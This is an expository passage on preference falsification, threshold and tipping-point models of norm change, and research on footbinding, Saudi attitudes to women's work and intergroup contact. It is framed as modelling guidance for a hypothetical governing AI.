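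A record of private opinion before 1989 exists because communist parties ran anonymous surveys and kept the results secret. The surveys found considerably more doubt than public speech suggested, but also substantial belief in socialist institutions. The results varied little until 1985, and then faith in communism fell sharply. Citizens had long hidden their views, and many had also changed them recently. A model that explained 1989 entirely by people no longer hiding their views would miss that recent change.

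Protest can change both the perceived norm and private views. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) compares Kuran's account with that of the political scientist Susanne Lohmann and notes that in both, early protesters reveal information that an authoritarian state had kept scarce. Learning how many others are discontented changes what people perceive as the norm, and learning how the state behaves can also change their private views.

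*The 'Velvet Revolution' and the Limits of Rational Choice Models* (Saxonberg 1999) draws on interviews with former student leaders and activists to question how well theories of this kind fit Czechoslovakia. Many people enjoyed the demonstrations, so taking part was not the burden that standard theories assume. The organizers' main problem was letting workers know that police had beaten peaceful students, that a general strike was coming and that large crowds were already turning out. Factory guards often refused to admit the students until they brought famous actors along.

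The communication problem fits Kuran's theory well, since news of large crowds raises S in his model. Saxonberg's other objection, that the value of taking part changes over time, is harder to fit into the theory. A model fitted to people's willingness to protest in October 1989 would have been out of date by late November.

### How thresholds magnify small differences

A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must already be acting before she will act too. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1, one of 2, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins in, and each new rioter brings in the next until all 100 are rioting.

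Suppose someone whose threshold is 2 takes the place of the person whose threshold is 1. The person whose threshold is 0 still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. A newspaper would probably describe a mob in the first case and a lone vandal among peaceful bystanders in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

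The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

where r(t) is the share of people taking part at time t and F[r] is the share whose threshold is r or lower. Participation stops growing when F[r] = r. Granovetter applied this rule to thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25%. As the standard deviation increases, the final number of rioters in a crowd of 100 climbs slowly to about six, and then jumps to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passes about 12.2. The table uses his equation to follow two crowds on either side of that point.

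| Round | Taking part, standard deviation 12 | Taking part, standard deviation 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% |
| 3 | 3% | 6% |
| 6 | 4% | 10% |
| 9 | 4% | 23% |
| 10 | 4% | 45% |
| 11 | 4% | 94% |

After the first round, participation in the two crowds differs by less than one percentage point, too little for a survey of 1,000 people to detect reliably. Participation in the second crowd then rises by one or two points a round, which a model of steady drift would track well until about the seventh round. Average opinion can't be used to predict which crowd will change, because both have the same average threshold.

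It also matters whom people can see. Granovetter describes someone with a threshold of 50% in a crowd where 48 of 100 people are rioting. She stays out if she counts everyone equally. But if she gives friends double weight, and 15 of her 20 friends are rioting, the share she perceives is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and she joins.

Chance can also decide the result, so two cities with identical opinions could have very different histories. Suppose thresholds in a city are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 form at random. More than half of these crowds will produce no rioters or only one, because no one in the crowd has a threshold of 0%, or no one has a threshold of 1%.

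Real people don't act exactly at their thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated Granovetter's crowds in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, adding a little individual randomness so that people acted against their thresholds about 3% of the time on average. Without this randomness, a quarter of the crowds at the critical point reached nearly full participation and the rest failed, so no crowd was close to the average of 25%. When randomness was added, all crowds of 100 reached full participation within 25 steps, because a few people acted early and filled the gaps that would have stopped the cascade. Crowds of 1,000 took 10 steps, while groups of 10 remained unpredictable.

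Randomness also started some cascades in groups that had too few natural instigators. Individual slips largely cancel out in a survey average, but they can determine what a whole group does. The steps in these simulations don't correspond to days or years, so the result can't be used to predict when a cascade would happen. A model should report the chance of each outcome, such as "one in four that nearly everyone switches", rather than an average that no real public would match.

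### The life cycle of a norm

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the idea of a norm cascade to law in *Social Norms and Social Roles* (1996). In his account, as more people criticize a norm, doing so harms their reputations less, until those who still follow the norm face disapproval instead. He called the people who start this process norm entrepreneurs.

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divided the process into three stages in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). They wrote about norms between states, such as women's suffrage and the ban on land mines. The last column of the table applies their stages to public opinion surveys.

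| Stage | What drives it | What surveys would probably show |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others | A vocal minority, with the perceived norm unchanged |
| Cascade | Others follow for legitimacy, reputation and esteem | Fast change in speech and in the perceived norm |
| Internalization | Habit, law and professional training | Private views in line with speech, and little debate |

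Finnemore and Sikkink place the start of a cascade at roughly the point where a third of states have adopted the norm. About 60 states supported the land-mine ban by the spring of 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. They stress that many new norms never reach that point. The stages are easier to identify afterwards than at the time, so a model can use them as descriptions but can't assume that one will lead to the next.

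Internalization is the least understood stage. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose that people use deliberate reasoning to follow explicit norms, which they can put into words. Other norms become implicit through experience, and people follow these automatically without being able to say why. In this theory, preferences can also form through social life, whereas Kuran's 1989 model takes private preferences as given.

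Kuran similarly argued in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies* that young people who hear only the approved view may come to hold it sincerely, because their elders never voice their doubts. A model should therefore let public speech change private views slowly, mainly among the young.

### The end of footbinding

For centuries, Chinese families crippled young girls by binding their feet. The practice outlasted an imperial ban in the 1660s but later disappeared within about a generation. Political scientist Gerry Mackie's *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) cites figures from Tinghsien, a conservative rural district south of Beijing, where the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and practically zero in 1919.

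Mackie explains both the persistence and the collapse of footbinding by the marriage market. If every family expects a bride to have bound feet, even parents who hate the practice risk their daughter's chances of marrying by leaving her feet unbound. No family can safely stop alone, but families that marry among themselves can stop together. From the 1870s, and on a larger scale from the 1890s, reformers founded societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The reformers also told people that women elsewhere did not bind their feet.

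This account doesn't require a change in values. Parents could have wanted a good marriage for their daughters all along, and stopped binding their feet because they expected other parents to stop. The account fits the emergence and cascade stages well, but it doesn't require internalization, at least at first, because a pledge works even for parents who still find small feet beautiful.

The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates offer a rival explanation in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), based on interviews with about 1,800 elderly women in rural China. They argue that binding kept young girls sitting at home, where they spun yarn and did other handwork that their families sold. Factory goods destroyed the value of this work, which removed the reason for binding. In a related study of about 7,300 rural women, Melissa Brown and colleagues (2012) found little sign that bound feet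 helped women marry into richer families. This weakens the idea that families used binding to move up in society, though binding might still have been a minimum requirement for any respectable match.

Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *The Honor Code* (2010), puts more weight on national honor, arguing that educated Chinese became ashamed of how footbinding looked to foreigners. An imperial edict also opposed footbinding in 1902, and the new republic banned it in 1912. But an earlier ban had failed, so law alone is unlikely to explain why the practice ended.

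The speed of the change in Tinghsien doesn't show which explanation is right, because factory yarn, reform campaigns and new laws all arrived in the same decades. Mackie's explanation predicts that families who intermarry will stop binding feet at about the same time, and that pledges will make them stop sooner. The labor explanation predicts that villages will stop when their handwork loses its market, whether or not anyone has made a pledge. Reformers worked mainly in cities, which makes the labor explanation more plausible for remote villages. A governing AI that inferred a cascade from the speed alone would put its effort into pledges where changes in work might matter more.

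Foot-binding is hard to reverse, so the share of all Chinese women with bound feet fell slowly as older women died. An analyst who tracked only that share would have mistaken the change for ordinary generational replacement, although parents had stopped binding their daughters' feet within about twenty years.

### Saudi husbands and women's work

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott tested whether correcting people's beliefs about a norm changes their behavior. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and grouped them into sessions of 30 men from the same area. On average, each man knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid the men for guessing accurately how many others in their session had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

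The researchers told a random half of the men the true number. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Of the men who had not been told the number, 23% chose the app, and the share was 9 percentage points higher among those who had. The increase came from men who had underestimated support, whose sign-up rate rose from 21% to about 33%. The information had no effect on the rest.

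Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men again. Among the uninformed men, 6% said their wife had applied for a job outside the home, and the share was 10 points higher among the informed men. For job interviews, the share was 1% among the uninformed men and 5 points higher among the informed. The study was too small to establish whether more of the informed men's wives were working.

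A second experiment gave the information to women. A survey company offered about 300 female job-seekers a choice between interviewing people by phone from home and in malls for 20% more pay. It told a random group of them that 82% of young married Saudi men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. This raised the share choosing the mall job from 18% to 33%.

Even random errors would mostly have been underestimates, because actual support was so high. In a typical session about 26 of 30 men supported women's work, so a wrong guess could be at most 4 too high but up to 26 too low. The same applies to the American landlords, who were all willing to rent to unmarried couples, so no guess about the others could have been too high. A model should therefore give more weight to what people do after learning the true figure, which the Saudi experiments measured directly.

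The men's private views probably changed little. The researchers didn't ask about them again after giving the information, but the effect was just as large among men who had supported women's work from the start. Among the 65 men who had opposed it, sign-ups also rose by about 11 points, but the group was too small for a reliable conclusion. Some of them may have changed their minds, or they may have followed the norm once they knew what it was.

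Agreement that women "should be allowed" to work is also a narrow measure of what people value. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely reproduced the underestimation among male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, but found markedly different patterns on three questions about how women's work affects the family. A governing AI shouldn't assume that people who misjudge support for one statement misjudge support for related ones in the same way.

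### An election result and anti-immigrant views

New information can make hostility easier to express in the same way. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2017), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, began their first experiment two weeks before the 2016 American presidential election. According to Kellogg Insight, the magazine of Northwestern University's business school, they recruited roughly 450 people online in eight solidly pro-Trump states. They offered each person a small payment for authorizing a donation to an anti-immigration organization. They promised some people anonymity and led the others to expect that a surveyor would know their choice. They also told half the participants that Donald Trump was certain to win their state.

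| What participants heard about Trump's chances | Accepted anonymously | Accepted when a surveyor might know |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 34% |
| He was certain to win their state | 47% | 46% |

Among people who did not receive the information, being observed cut acceptance by 20 points. The gap between observed and anonymous acceptance almost disappeared among those who received it, and after Trump's victory it also disappeared among those who had not. Anonymous acceptance did not rise, so the information seems to have changed what people would do openly while leaving their private views about the same. With only about 110 people in each group, the margin of error on any comparison is around 13 points, so a moderate gap may have remained or private views may have changed slightly.

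In a commentary on the experiment, the sociologist Livingston (2017) cautions that it covered only one election and that other events that autumn could also have affected people. This objection applies to the comparison before and after the vote, but not to the effect of the information the researchers assigned at random. The observer was also a stranger, and people may respond differently to family or colleagues.

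In a second experiment, participants could penalize a person whose views they disliked when dividing money with them. Participants judged a person less harshly for publicly expressing a view they disagreed with if most people around that person shared the view. When the person held the view only in private, the views of the people around them made no difference. The perceived norm thus affected both the people who spoke and those who might have penalized them, and each change can reinforce the other.

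The 12-point rise reflects a change in the perceived norm and in public speech. A governing AI that saw only the public column might mistake it for growing hostility to immigrants and tighten immigration policy to match. The change still calls for a response even if values have stayed the same, because immigrants may face more abuse as a result.

A cascade can stop or reverse. In *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Kuran says that decades of state control over religion in Turkey created hidden resentment, which helped bring Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's movement to power. He says that the movement then became repressive itself and that religiosity has since fallen. Mounk recalls that Kuran suggested after the 2016 election that a cascade might carry American opinion sharply to the right, and says that this clearly had not happened.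 Greater willingness to express one kind of view is weak evidence of a coming shift across a whole society.

### Measuring hidden views

The simplest method is to promise anonymity, which works if people believe the promise. They have less reason to believe it when the organization asking the questions also has power over them, as a governing AI would if it ran both the surveys and the housing office. An independent body could collect the answers and pass on only totals. Researchers can also promise anonymity to a random half of the respondents and tell the other half that someone will see their answers. The difference between the two groups' answers estimates the effect of being observed, as in the donation experiment, but it misses anything people hide even when promised anonymity.

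A list experiment gives respondents more privacy. Researchers show one random group a list of statements, for example four, and ask only how many each person agrees with. A second group sees the same four plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.9, about 80% agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody has revealed a personal view. In their national survey of about 1,500 young married Saudi men, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott found 82% support for women working outside the home when they asked directly and 80% with a list experiment, so the men don't seem to have been hiding much from the researchers.

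The estimate is less precise than one from a direct question because answers to the other statements add variation. If 1,000 people take part and the number of those statements they agree with has a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, compared with 3 for a direct question. Matching the direct question's precision would take about sixteen times as many people. The method also fails to protect anyone who agrees with every statement on the list, since her total reveals that she agrees with the sensitive one. Careless answers can bias the result, and so can a sensitive statement that changes how people read the others. The method estimates only a group total, so it can't provide a model with any individual's views.

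Money helps in two ways. Paying people for accurate guesses encourages them to think carefully about what others believe, which improves estimates of the perceived norm. But the payment depends on how others answered the survey, so people who think others lied may guess the lies instead of the true views. The Saudi researchers checked for this by also asking what others truly believed, and the guesses were very similar. Making people give up something, such as a gift card, to act on a stated view tests whether they will do so. Their choice also depends on how much they need the money, so a poor man who takes the gift card may support women's work as firmly as a rich man who signs up his wife.

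No method can recover a view that a person has never formed, and some people may not have formed one where public debate has been narrow for decades. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott suggest that conducting polls and publicizing the results could itself change important behavior in some societies. In town B, an agency that published its first accurate survey of private views might start the cascade it was trying to forecast, so its model would have to include the effects of publication.

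## Estimating when a minority can tip a norm

Most groups that defy a norm fail to change it, but a few change it for everyone. A model that could predict which groups will succeed would anticipate changes that a trend line misses. It would need an estimate of the norm's tipping point. Researchers have looked for tipping points in simulations and paid experiments, and their answers differ, largely because the tipping point depends on what people gain from a change, what they lose by acting early and how much their thresholds for joining in vary.

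### Ten percent in a simulation

A widely quoted low figure comes from a computer model in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011). Each person in the model holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, a random speaker voices an opinion she holds to a random listener. If the listener already holds it, both of them drop any other opinion. If not, the listener adds it to the one she has. A committed minority holds A and never changes, while everyone else starts with B.

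When the minority is smaller than about 10%, the expected time until everyone holds A grows exponentially with population size, so in a large society the change effectively never happens. Above 10%, the time grows only with the logarithm of the population, so doubling the population adds only a fixed amount of time. Just below this tipping point, about 65% of people still hold only B, and just above it that share drops to zero.

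In *Minority Rules* (2011), Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's announcement of the result, research director Boleslaw Szymanski compared the finding to the fall of the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt that year. The comparison goes well beyond the model. Xie and colleagues chose their rules for opinions that people can change with little risk or effort, whereas joining a protest against a dictator can be very dangerous. The simulation also contains nobody committed to B, so in any finite population the minority always wins eventually and only the time it takes varies.

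### Twenty-five percent in a naming game

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, looked for a tipping point among real people. They recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired the members of a group at random and showed both partners the same photograph of a face. Each partner typed a name for the face, and both earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Afterwards, the partners saw only each other's choice. Nobody knew the group's size. Every group soon settled on a single name.

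The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In five groups, confederates made up at most 21% of the total, and all five groups kept the old name. By the last round, an average of only 6% of the ordinary participants in these groups were using the new one. In the other five groups, confederates made up 25% to 31%, and most of the ordinary participants switched in every group. In one matched pair of groups, the one that switched had just one more confederate than the one that didn't. Ten small groups are too few to locate the tipping point precisely, and none had a minority between 21% and 25%.

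Centola and colleagues explain the result with a model of memory. Each person recalls her last M partners and picks the name that would have matched more of them. Suppose a quarter of the group always uses the new name and everyone else still uses the old one. Someone who remembers three partners will find the new name in the majority about 16% of the time, compared with about 1.4% for someone who remembers twelve. The minority therefore has to be larger when people have longer memories.

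Participants behaved roughly as if they remembered 9 to 13 rounds, an assumption that correctly predicted 80% of their choices. With a memory of 12 rounds and a large population, the model's tipping point is 24.3%. It stays well below 50% even when people remember more than 100 rounds. Differences in memory may explain part of the gap between 24.3% and the 10% in the earlier simulation, where a person can abandon opinion B after hearing A twice in a row.

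Centola and colleagues don't expect 25% to be a universal threshold, and note that people's emotional commitment to established behavior can add resistance that their experiment left out. When they gave simulated people a bias toward the old name, the minority needed was only slightly larger. But the researchers chose the strength of that bias themselves, and nobody has measured how it compares with such things as a family's attachment to a religious custom.

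### When people want change and don't act

Nobody in the naming game had a reason to prefer one name to the other. But norms often come under pressure because people start to want something else. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) describe a laboratory experiment that includes such a change. They divided 1,020 students into 54 societies, most of 20 people. In each round, every student met a random partner, and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more by choosing blue, so blue became the norm.

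Preferences then shifted gradually. In each round, anyone who still earned more from blue had a 10% chance of switching to earning more from green, according to *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy* (Efferson 2021), a commentary on the experiment. At that rate, about half of a society prefers green after seven rounds and about three-quarters after fourteen. Everyone knew the rate, so people could not be badly wrong about what others wanted. But partners who chose different colors both paid a penalty, which was larger for the person with the rarer color, so the first people to choose green faced the largest penalties.

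Let b be the benefit of choosing the color one prefers and p the maximum penalty for not conforming. If a share q of the society chooses green, someone who picks green can expect to pay p(1 − 2q) more in penalties than someone who picks blue. Green becomes the better choice for a person who prefers it once b exceeds this extra cost, which gives the formula

tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

If the benefit is 14% of the penalty, the threshold is 0.5 − 0.07, or 43%. At 40%, the threshold is 0.5 − 0.20, or 30%, and at 54% it is 0.5 − 0.27, or 23%. The researchers reached the 30% threshold by raising the benefit and the 23% threshold by cutting the penalty. They ran nine versions of the experiment, with six societies in each.

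| Version | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Low benefit, high penalty | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Higher benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences in round 14 | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about typical preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Ten people instead of 20 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
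| Reward for the earliest leaders | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Instant information about others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The formula gives the point at which following becomes worthwhile, but somebody has to act before that. Andreoni and colleagues give each person a threshold of 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)b/p, where γ is how many rounds sooner she thinks the change will come if she departs from the norm. If her threshold is zero or less, she is willing to go first. They estimated that γ has a mean of 1.73 and a standard deviation of 1.91. If γ is normally distributed, about 55% of the people who prefer green would go first when b/p is 0.4, but only about 1% would when it is 0.14. The number of people willing to go first therefore falls quickly as the penalty grows relative to the benefit. In the researchers' simulations, change was almost certain when the tipping threshold was below 35% and very unlikely when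 it was much above that.

Their model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 societies in the first four versions. The researchers estimated the model partly from those same societies, which inflates that figure, but the model also predicted well in versions they had left out of the estimation.

In the six societies with a 43% threshold and no other help, the share choosing green never passed 20%, according to VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a summary by the same researchers. By the end, nearly everyone would have been better off if everyone had switched. An outdated norm can persist when everyone wants it gone, even without the mistaken beliefs that held back Saudi husbands. A governing AI that inferred values from behavior would have reported overwhelming support for blue.

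Participants who could set the penalty themselves raised it over time, rather than lowering it once they preferred green. People who still preferred blue chose high penalties from the start, and many of those who preferred green later did the same to avoid the losses of a messy transition. Some also raised the penalty after paying a large one themselves. Heavy disapproval of people who break a norm is therefore weak evidence that those who disapprove still value the norm.

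### Why a poll worked and faster news did not

The poll did not change the benefit or the penalty. In round 14, each person said which color she wanted the society to use, and everyone saw the result. Five of the six societies then abandoned blue, compared with none of the six without a poll. If the poll had made no difference and five of these twelve societies were going to change anyway, all five would be in the polled group by chance about once in 130 times.

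A likely explanation for the poll's effect is that it gave people a shared moment when each could expect the others to move. It can't have worked mainly by correcting a false belief about preferences, since everyone already knew how fast those were shifting. This explanation qualifies the earlier case of town C, where people already knew each other's views and a poll seemed of little use. If the neighbors themselves impose the penalty, publishing their views might be enough to end the norm.

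Instant information about what others were choosing had almost no effect on how many societies changed. It reduced the number of attempts, because potential pioneers quickly saw that nearly everyone was still choosing blue. News about what people prefer and news about what they do can therefore have opposite effects on a society, so a model should record which kind people have seen.

Smaller societies changed more often, but their transitions were long and their members earned less on average than in any other version. A forecast that people will abandon a norm should include how long they will be divided between the old norm and the new one, because that period can leave them worse off than the old norm did.

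### Why the published figures disagree

*The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (Everall, Tschofenig et al., 2025) reviewed research on how norms and behavior spread through networks. It found an average tipping point of 24% in models and 27% in empirical studies, within a range of 10% to 43%. These averages are only weak support for a general rule of about a quarter, because they rest on just 12 articles and the review counted only cases in which a minority grew into a majority. A norm that no minority could overturn would not affect the average, so a government can't use the average to estimate how likely a minority of 25% is to succeed.

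The figures also cover different groups. The 25% in the naming game are committed people who never give up, while the 43% in the color experiment includes everyone departing from the norm at the time, many of whom might go back. Neither name had a higher payoff, so b was zero in the naming game and the formula would put its tipping threshold at 50%. A committed 25% could still win because chance runs of encounters kept converting a few of the others. A model has to distinguish the committed share from the share departing from the norm at a given time, since a quarter of a city attending a protest doesn't mean that a quarter of the city will hold out for years.

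Even with the definition fixed, the size of the minority needed depends on how thresholds are spread across the population. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, calculate how large a committed minority must be to get everyone else to join. The table applies their equations to three invented publics. The average threshold excludes the minority.

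| Thresholds of the other people | Average threshold | Minority needed | Result with a minority of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 50% | Any size above zero | Everyone joins |
| Bunched around 50% | 50% | 11% | Everyone joins |
| Increasingly common toward 100% | 67% | 50% | Change stops at 33% |

In the public with thresholds bunched around 50%, a minority of 10% would bring total participation to only 17%, while one of 12% would eventually win over everybody. These results describe very large populations. In a village of 100, chance differences in residents' thresholds mean that a minority of either size could tip the norm or fail to. The range of minority sizes for which the outcome is uncertain shrinks roughly with the square root of the population, so it is about ten times narrower in a town of 10,000.

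### Norms with moral stakes

*Social tipping points are probably overrated* (Özden, 2024) criticizes activists and journalists who apply the 25% figure to climate change or meat eating. People have no attachment to calling a stranger's face Mary rather than Sarah, but many see eating meat as part of their tradition. Özden adds that the experiment's participants won or lost 10 cents for matching or failing to match, and that they met each other one at a time, while people usually learn norms from families, groups of friends and the media. Özden also cites research that found a tipping point of 50% to 65% even for a choice as minor as using reusable mugs.

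The objection about attachment is the most serious. The objection about payment is weaker than it looks, because people were paid to match the majority, which at first protected the old name. This kind of payment is a reasonable substitute for social pressure, but not for the belief that one side is right.

Efferson makes a similar point with Sweden's change from driving on the left to driving on the right, which took ten minutes on a September morning in 1967. Drivers cared only about being on the same side as everyone else, and this preference was universal and stable. Few moral norms have any of these features. The color experiment relaxed all three, but its participants preferred green only because the researchers paid them to.

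Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022), in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, tested what happens when a choice is tied to people's identity. They recruited just over 800 Americans in the weeks around the 2020 presidential election and put them in groups of 12, each all Democrats or all Republicans. Paired members earned more if they chose the same one of two options, and at first both options paid the same. Once a group had settled on one, the researchers changed the payments for a random half of its members, so that they would earn more by switching whatever their partners did.

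In some groups, the options were labeled with the neutral symbols @ and #. In these groups, the change spread to people whose payments had not changed, reaching 69% of the maximum possible spillover. Since half of the group was targeted, about 85% ended up choosing the new option. In the remaining groups, the options were labeled with pictures of a triumphant Donald Trump and a triumphant Joe Biden. Every Republican group settled on Trump and every Democratic group on Biden. After the payments changed, some people switched and others refused, partners kept failing to match, and the average spillover was no different from zero.

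Since each group contained supporters of only one party, conflict between neighbors can't explain the failure. Some people gave up money to avoid choosing the other side's picture, and those with the most polarized feelings about the parties were the least likely to switch. Pictures of the candidates around an election are a strong partisan cue, so a norm less closely tied to a party might still tip. But the payments were identical in both kinds of group, so a model with only benefits and penalties would have forecast the same result for both.

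The body promoting a change can trigger the same resistance. Ehret and colleagues describe how a council of local leaders in Kenya's Meru district banned female genital cutting in the 1950s. Many citizens saw the council as a puppet of the colonial government, and the ban seems to have strengthened their commitment to the practice. A governing AI's forecast therefore has to include who is promoting the change.

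### Divided populations

People in real populations also want different things, and Efferson warns that a tipping point may not exist when a public splits into one group that likes a behavior and another that rejects it. Suppose 55% of people will adopt a new norm once 10% of others have, and the remaining 45% will wait until 90% have. Once adoption passes 10%, it will climb to 55% and stop, even though a majority now follows the norm. A government that wanted to win over the rest would first have to persuade another 35% of the public directly.

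Efferson, Sonja Vogt and Ernst Fehr used a 2020 model to study whom to persuade in mixed populations of this kind. According to Everall and colleagues, they found that targeting people with moderate thresholds can work better than targeting those most eager for change. Persuading the eager adds little because they would probably have changed anyway. If an intervention is certain to work on everyone who receives it, a government may even do best to start with the most resistant and let the others follow.

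The hardest case is a public in which groups define themselves against each other. If one group refuses face masks because the other wears them, each new wearer in the second group gives the first another reason to refuse. A standard threshold model can't represent this, because it assumes that each additional adopter makes everyone else more willing to adopt. The model would need two thresholds for each person, one for her own group and one for the other, and would have to allow adoption by the other group to make her less willing. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) reaches the compatible conclusion that, in a model of environmental behavior, the same intervention can tip a norm, do little or provoke a backlash, depending on the mix of preferences and the cost of the new behavior.

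### Measuring each person's threshold

The distribution of thresholds is therefore the most useful thing to measure, and one way to measure it is to ask people directly. In research that Everall and colleagues describe, 4,086 Americans stated the smallest share of others who would have to support affirmative action before they would support it themselves. They were paid in a way designed to encourage honest answers. Many answers were at the extremes, as one would expect for a polarizing issue.

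But people may not know their own thresholds. In *Integrating behavioural experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions*, Tanase, Algesheimer and Mariani (2026) infer thresholds from people's choices instead. In one experiment, 296 people repeatedly chose which of several carbon-capture policies, if any, they would support. The policies differed in cost, starting date, distance from homes and other features, and participants saw what percentage of their peers supported each one. In a second experiment, 300 people chose among messaging apps that differed in their features and in the percentage of friends already using them.

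By varying everything at once over many choices, the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered to each person and how much the behavior of others did. They then calculated

threshold = resistance ÷ weight on others' behavior

Resistance is how much a person prefers the status quo to the new option when the new option is judged on its features alone. Weight is how much more attractive the new option would become to her if the share of others choosing it rose from 0% to 100%. Her threshold is her resistance divided by her weight, so a resistance of 0.6 and a weight of 2 give a threshold of 30%. If her resistance is negative, she likes the new option enough to choose it alone. If her weight is 2 but her resistance is 3, she would not choose it even if everyone else did. Others' choices can sway only people whose resistance is between zero and their weight.

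Social signals could sway the person's choice in 20% of the pairings of a person with an energy policy in one experiment, and in 61% of the pairings of a person with a messaging app in the other. So for most people and most of the policies, news of growing support would change nothing. Part of the difference probably has little to do with norms, because a messaging app is more useful when one's friends have it. A person's threshold also depends on the option. The same person may follow the crowd on one policy and ignore it on another, so a model can't give people fixed labels as leaders or followers.

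To check the method, Tanase and colleagues left out one of each person's choices at a time and predicted it from the rest. The estimated thresholds predicted these choices clearly better than random thresholds did, though that is an easy standard to beat. They also simulated how products and policies would spread through real friendship networks. The best people to start with depended on what it cost to recruit them, but the best strategy always used both the estimated thresholds and the network. For a forecast, this means the same number of early adopters can matter more in one neighborhood than in another.

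The choices were hypothetical, and respondents gave up nothing by supporting a policy in an online survey. An administrator could test the estimates against what people do when they have a real option, such as the job-matching app that the Saudi researchers offered. The method also assumes that each feature adds separately to an option's appeal, so it would miss someone who accepts a high cost only if the policy starts late.

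### From thresholds to a forecast

A model can apply Granovetter's rule to the thresholds of a representative sample to find where a change would stop spreading, but small errors in the thresholds can greatly alter the result. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people finds that 29% would drop a norm once 30% of others had. On that figure, the change would stall just short of 30%. But the margin of error is about 3 points, and if the true figure is 31%, the change could spread to the whole population. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 8,000 respondents.

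The model should therefore apply the rule many times, each time to a slightly different distribution of thresholds consistent with the survey, and report how often the norm falls. Some runs should include links to group identity that would stop a change from spreading.

Estimates of thresholds also go out of date as thresholds change. Tanase and colleagues assume that thresholds change much more slowly than behavior spreads, which is plausible for an app but less so for a norm under public dispute. In Efferson's simulation of a society like those in the color experiment, thresholds drift downward from the start, but behavior barely changes for five rounds. By the ninth, everyone has switched. Surveys of behavior would have given almost no warning, but repeating the same survey questions about thresholds would have shown the drift from the beginning.

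## Estimating the effect of contact between groups

People can come to think better of a group they distrust by working, living or playing sports with its members. This differs from the tipping of norms, in which people respond to what others do. Governments affect how much contact groups have when they draw school districts or allocate public housing, so a governing AI would need to estimate the effect of that contact. The most credible estimate of it fell by about three-quarters in the twenty years to 2026.

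### The contact hypothesis

The American merchant marine desegregated its crews in the 1940s. *Intergroup Contact Theory*, by Müller, Ninković and colleagues, describes a survey of white sailors. It found that prejudice was highest among men who had never sailed with a Black crewmate and lowest among those who had done so on four or more voyages.

In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the psychologist Gordon Allport turned such findings into the contact hypothesis. He proposed that contact reduces prejudice under four conditions: the groups have equal status in the situation, they share a goal, they cooperate to reach it, and authorities, law or custom support the contact. He expected casual contact without these conditions to increase prejudice.

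### People choose their contacts

A sailor who disliked Black people may have avoided mixed crews. If so, his prejudice explains his lack of contact, and we can learn little from the survey about how contact affects prejudice.

This kind of selection can produce a large gap even if contact has no effect. Suppose half of a town's residents are tolerant and rate a minority at 60 out of 100 on average, the other half rate it at 40, and having a friend in the minority doesn't change anyone's rating. Of the tolerant half, 70% have such a friend, compared with 30% of the other half. People with a friend in the minority then give an average rating of 54, and people without one give 46. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, this gap is 0.4 standard deviations.

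Pettigrew and Tropp (2006), in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory*, combined 515 studies of 250,089 people in 38 countries. The average effect was a reduction in prejudice of 0.43 standard deviations. They accepted that prejudiced people avoid contact, but cited research in which contact generally influenced prejudice more than prejudice influenced contact. They also separately analyzed studies that gave people little or no choice about contact, and concluded that selection did not explain their result. In their data, Allport's conditions strengthened the effect but were not essential to it.

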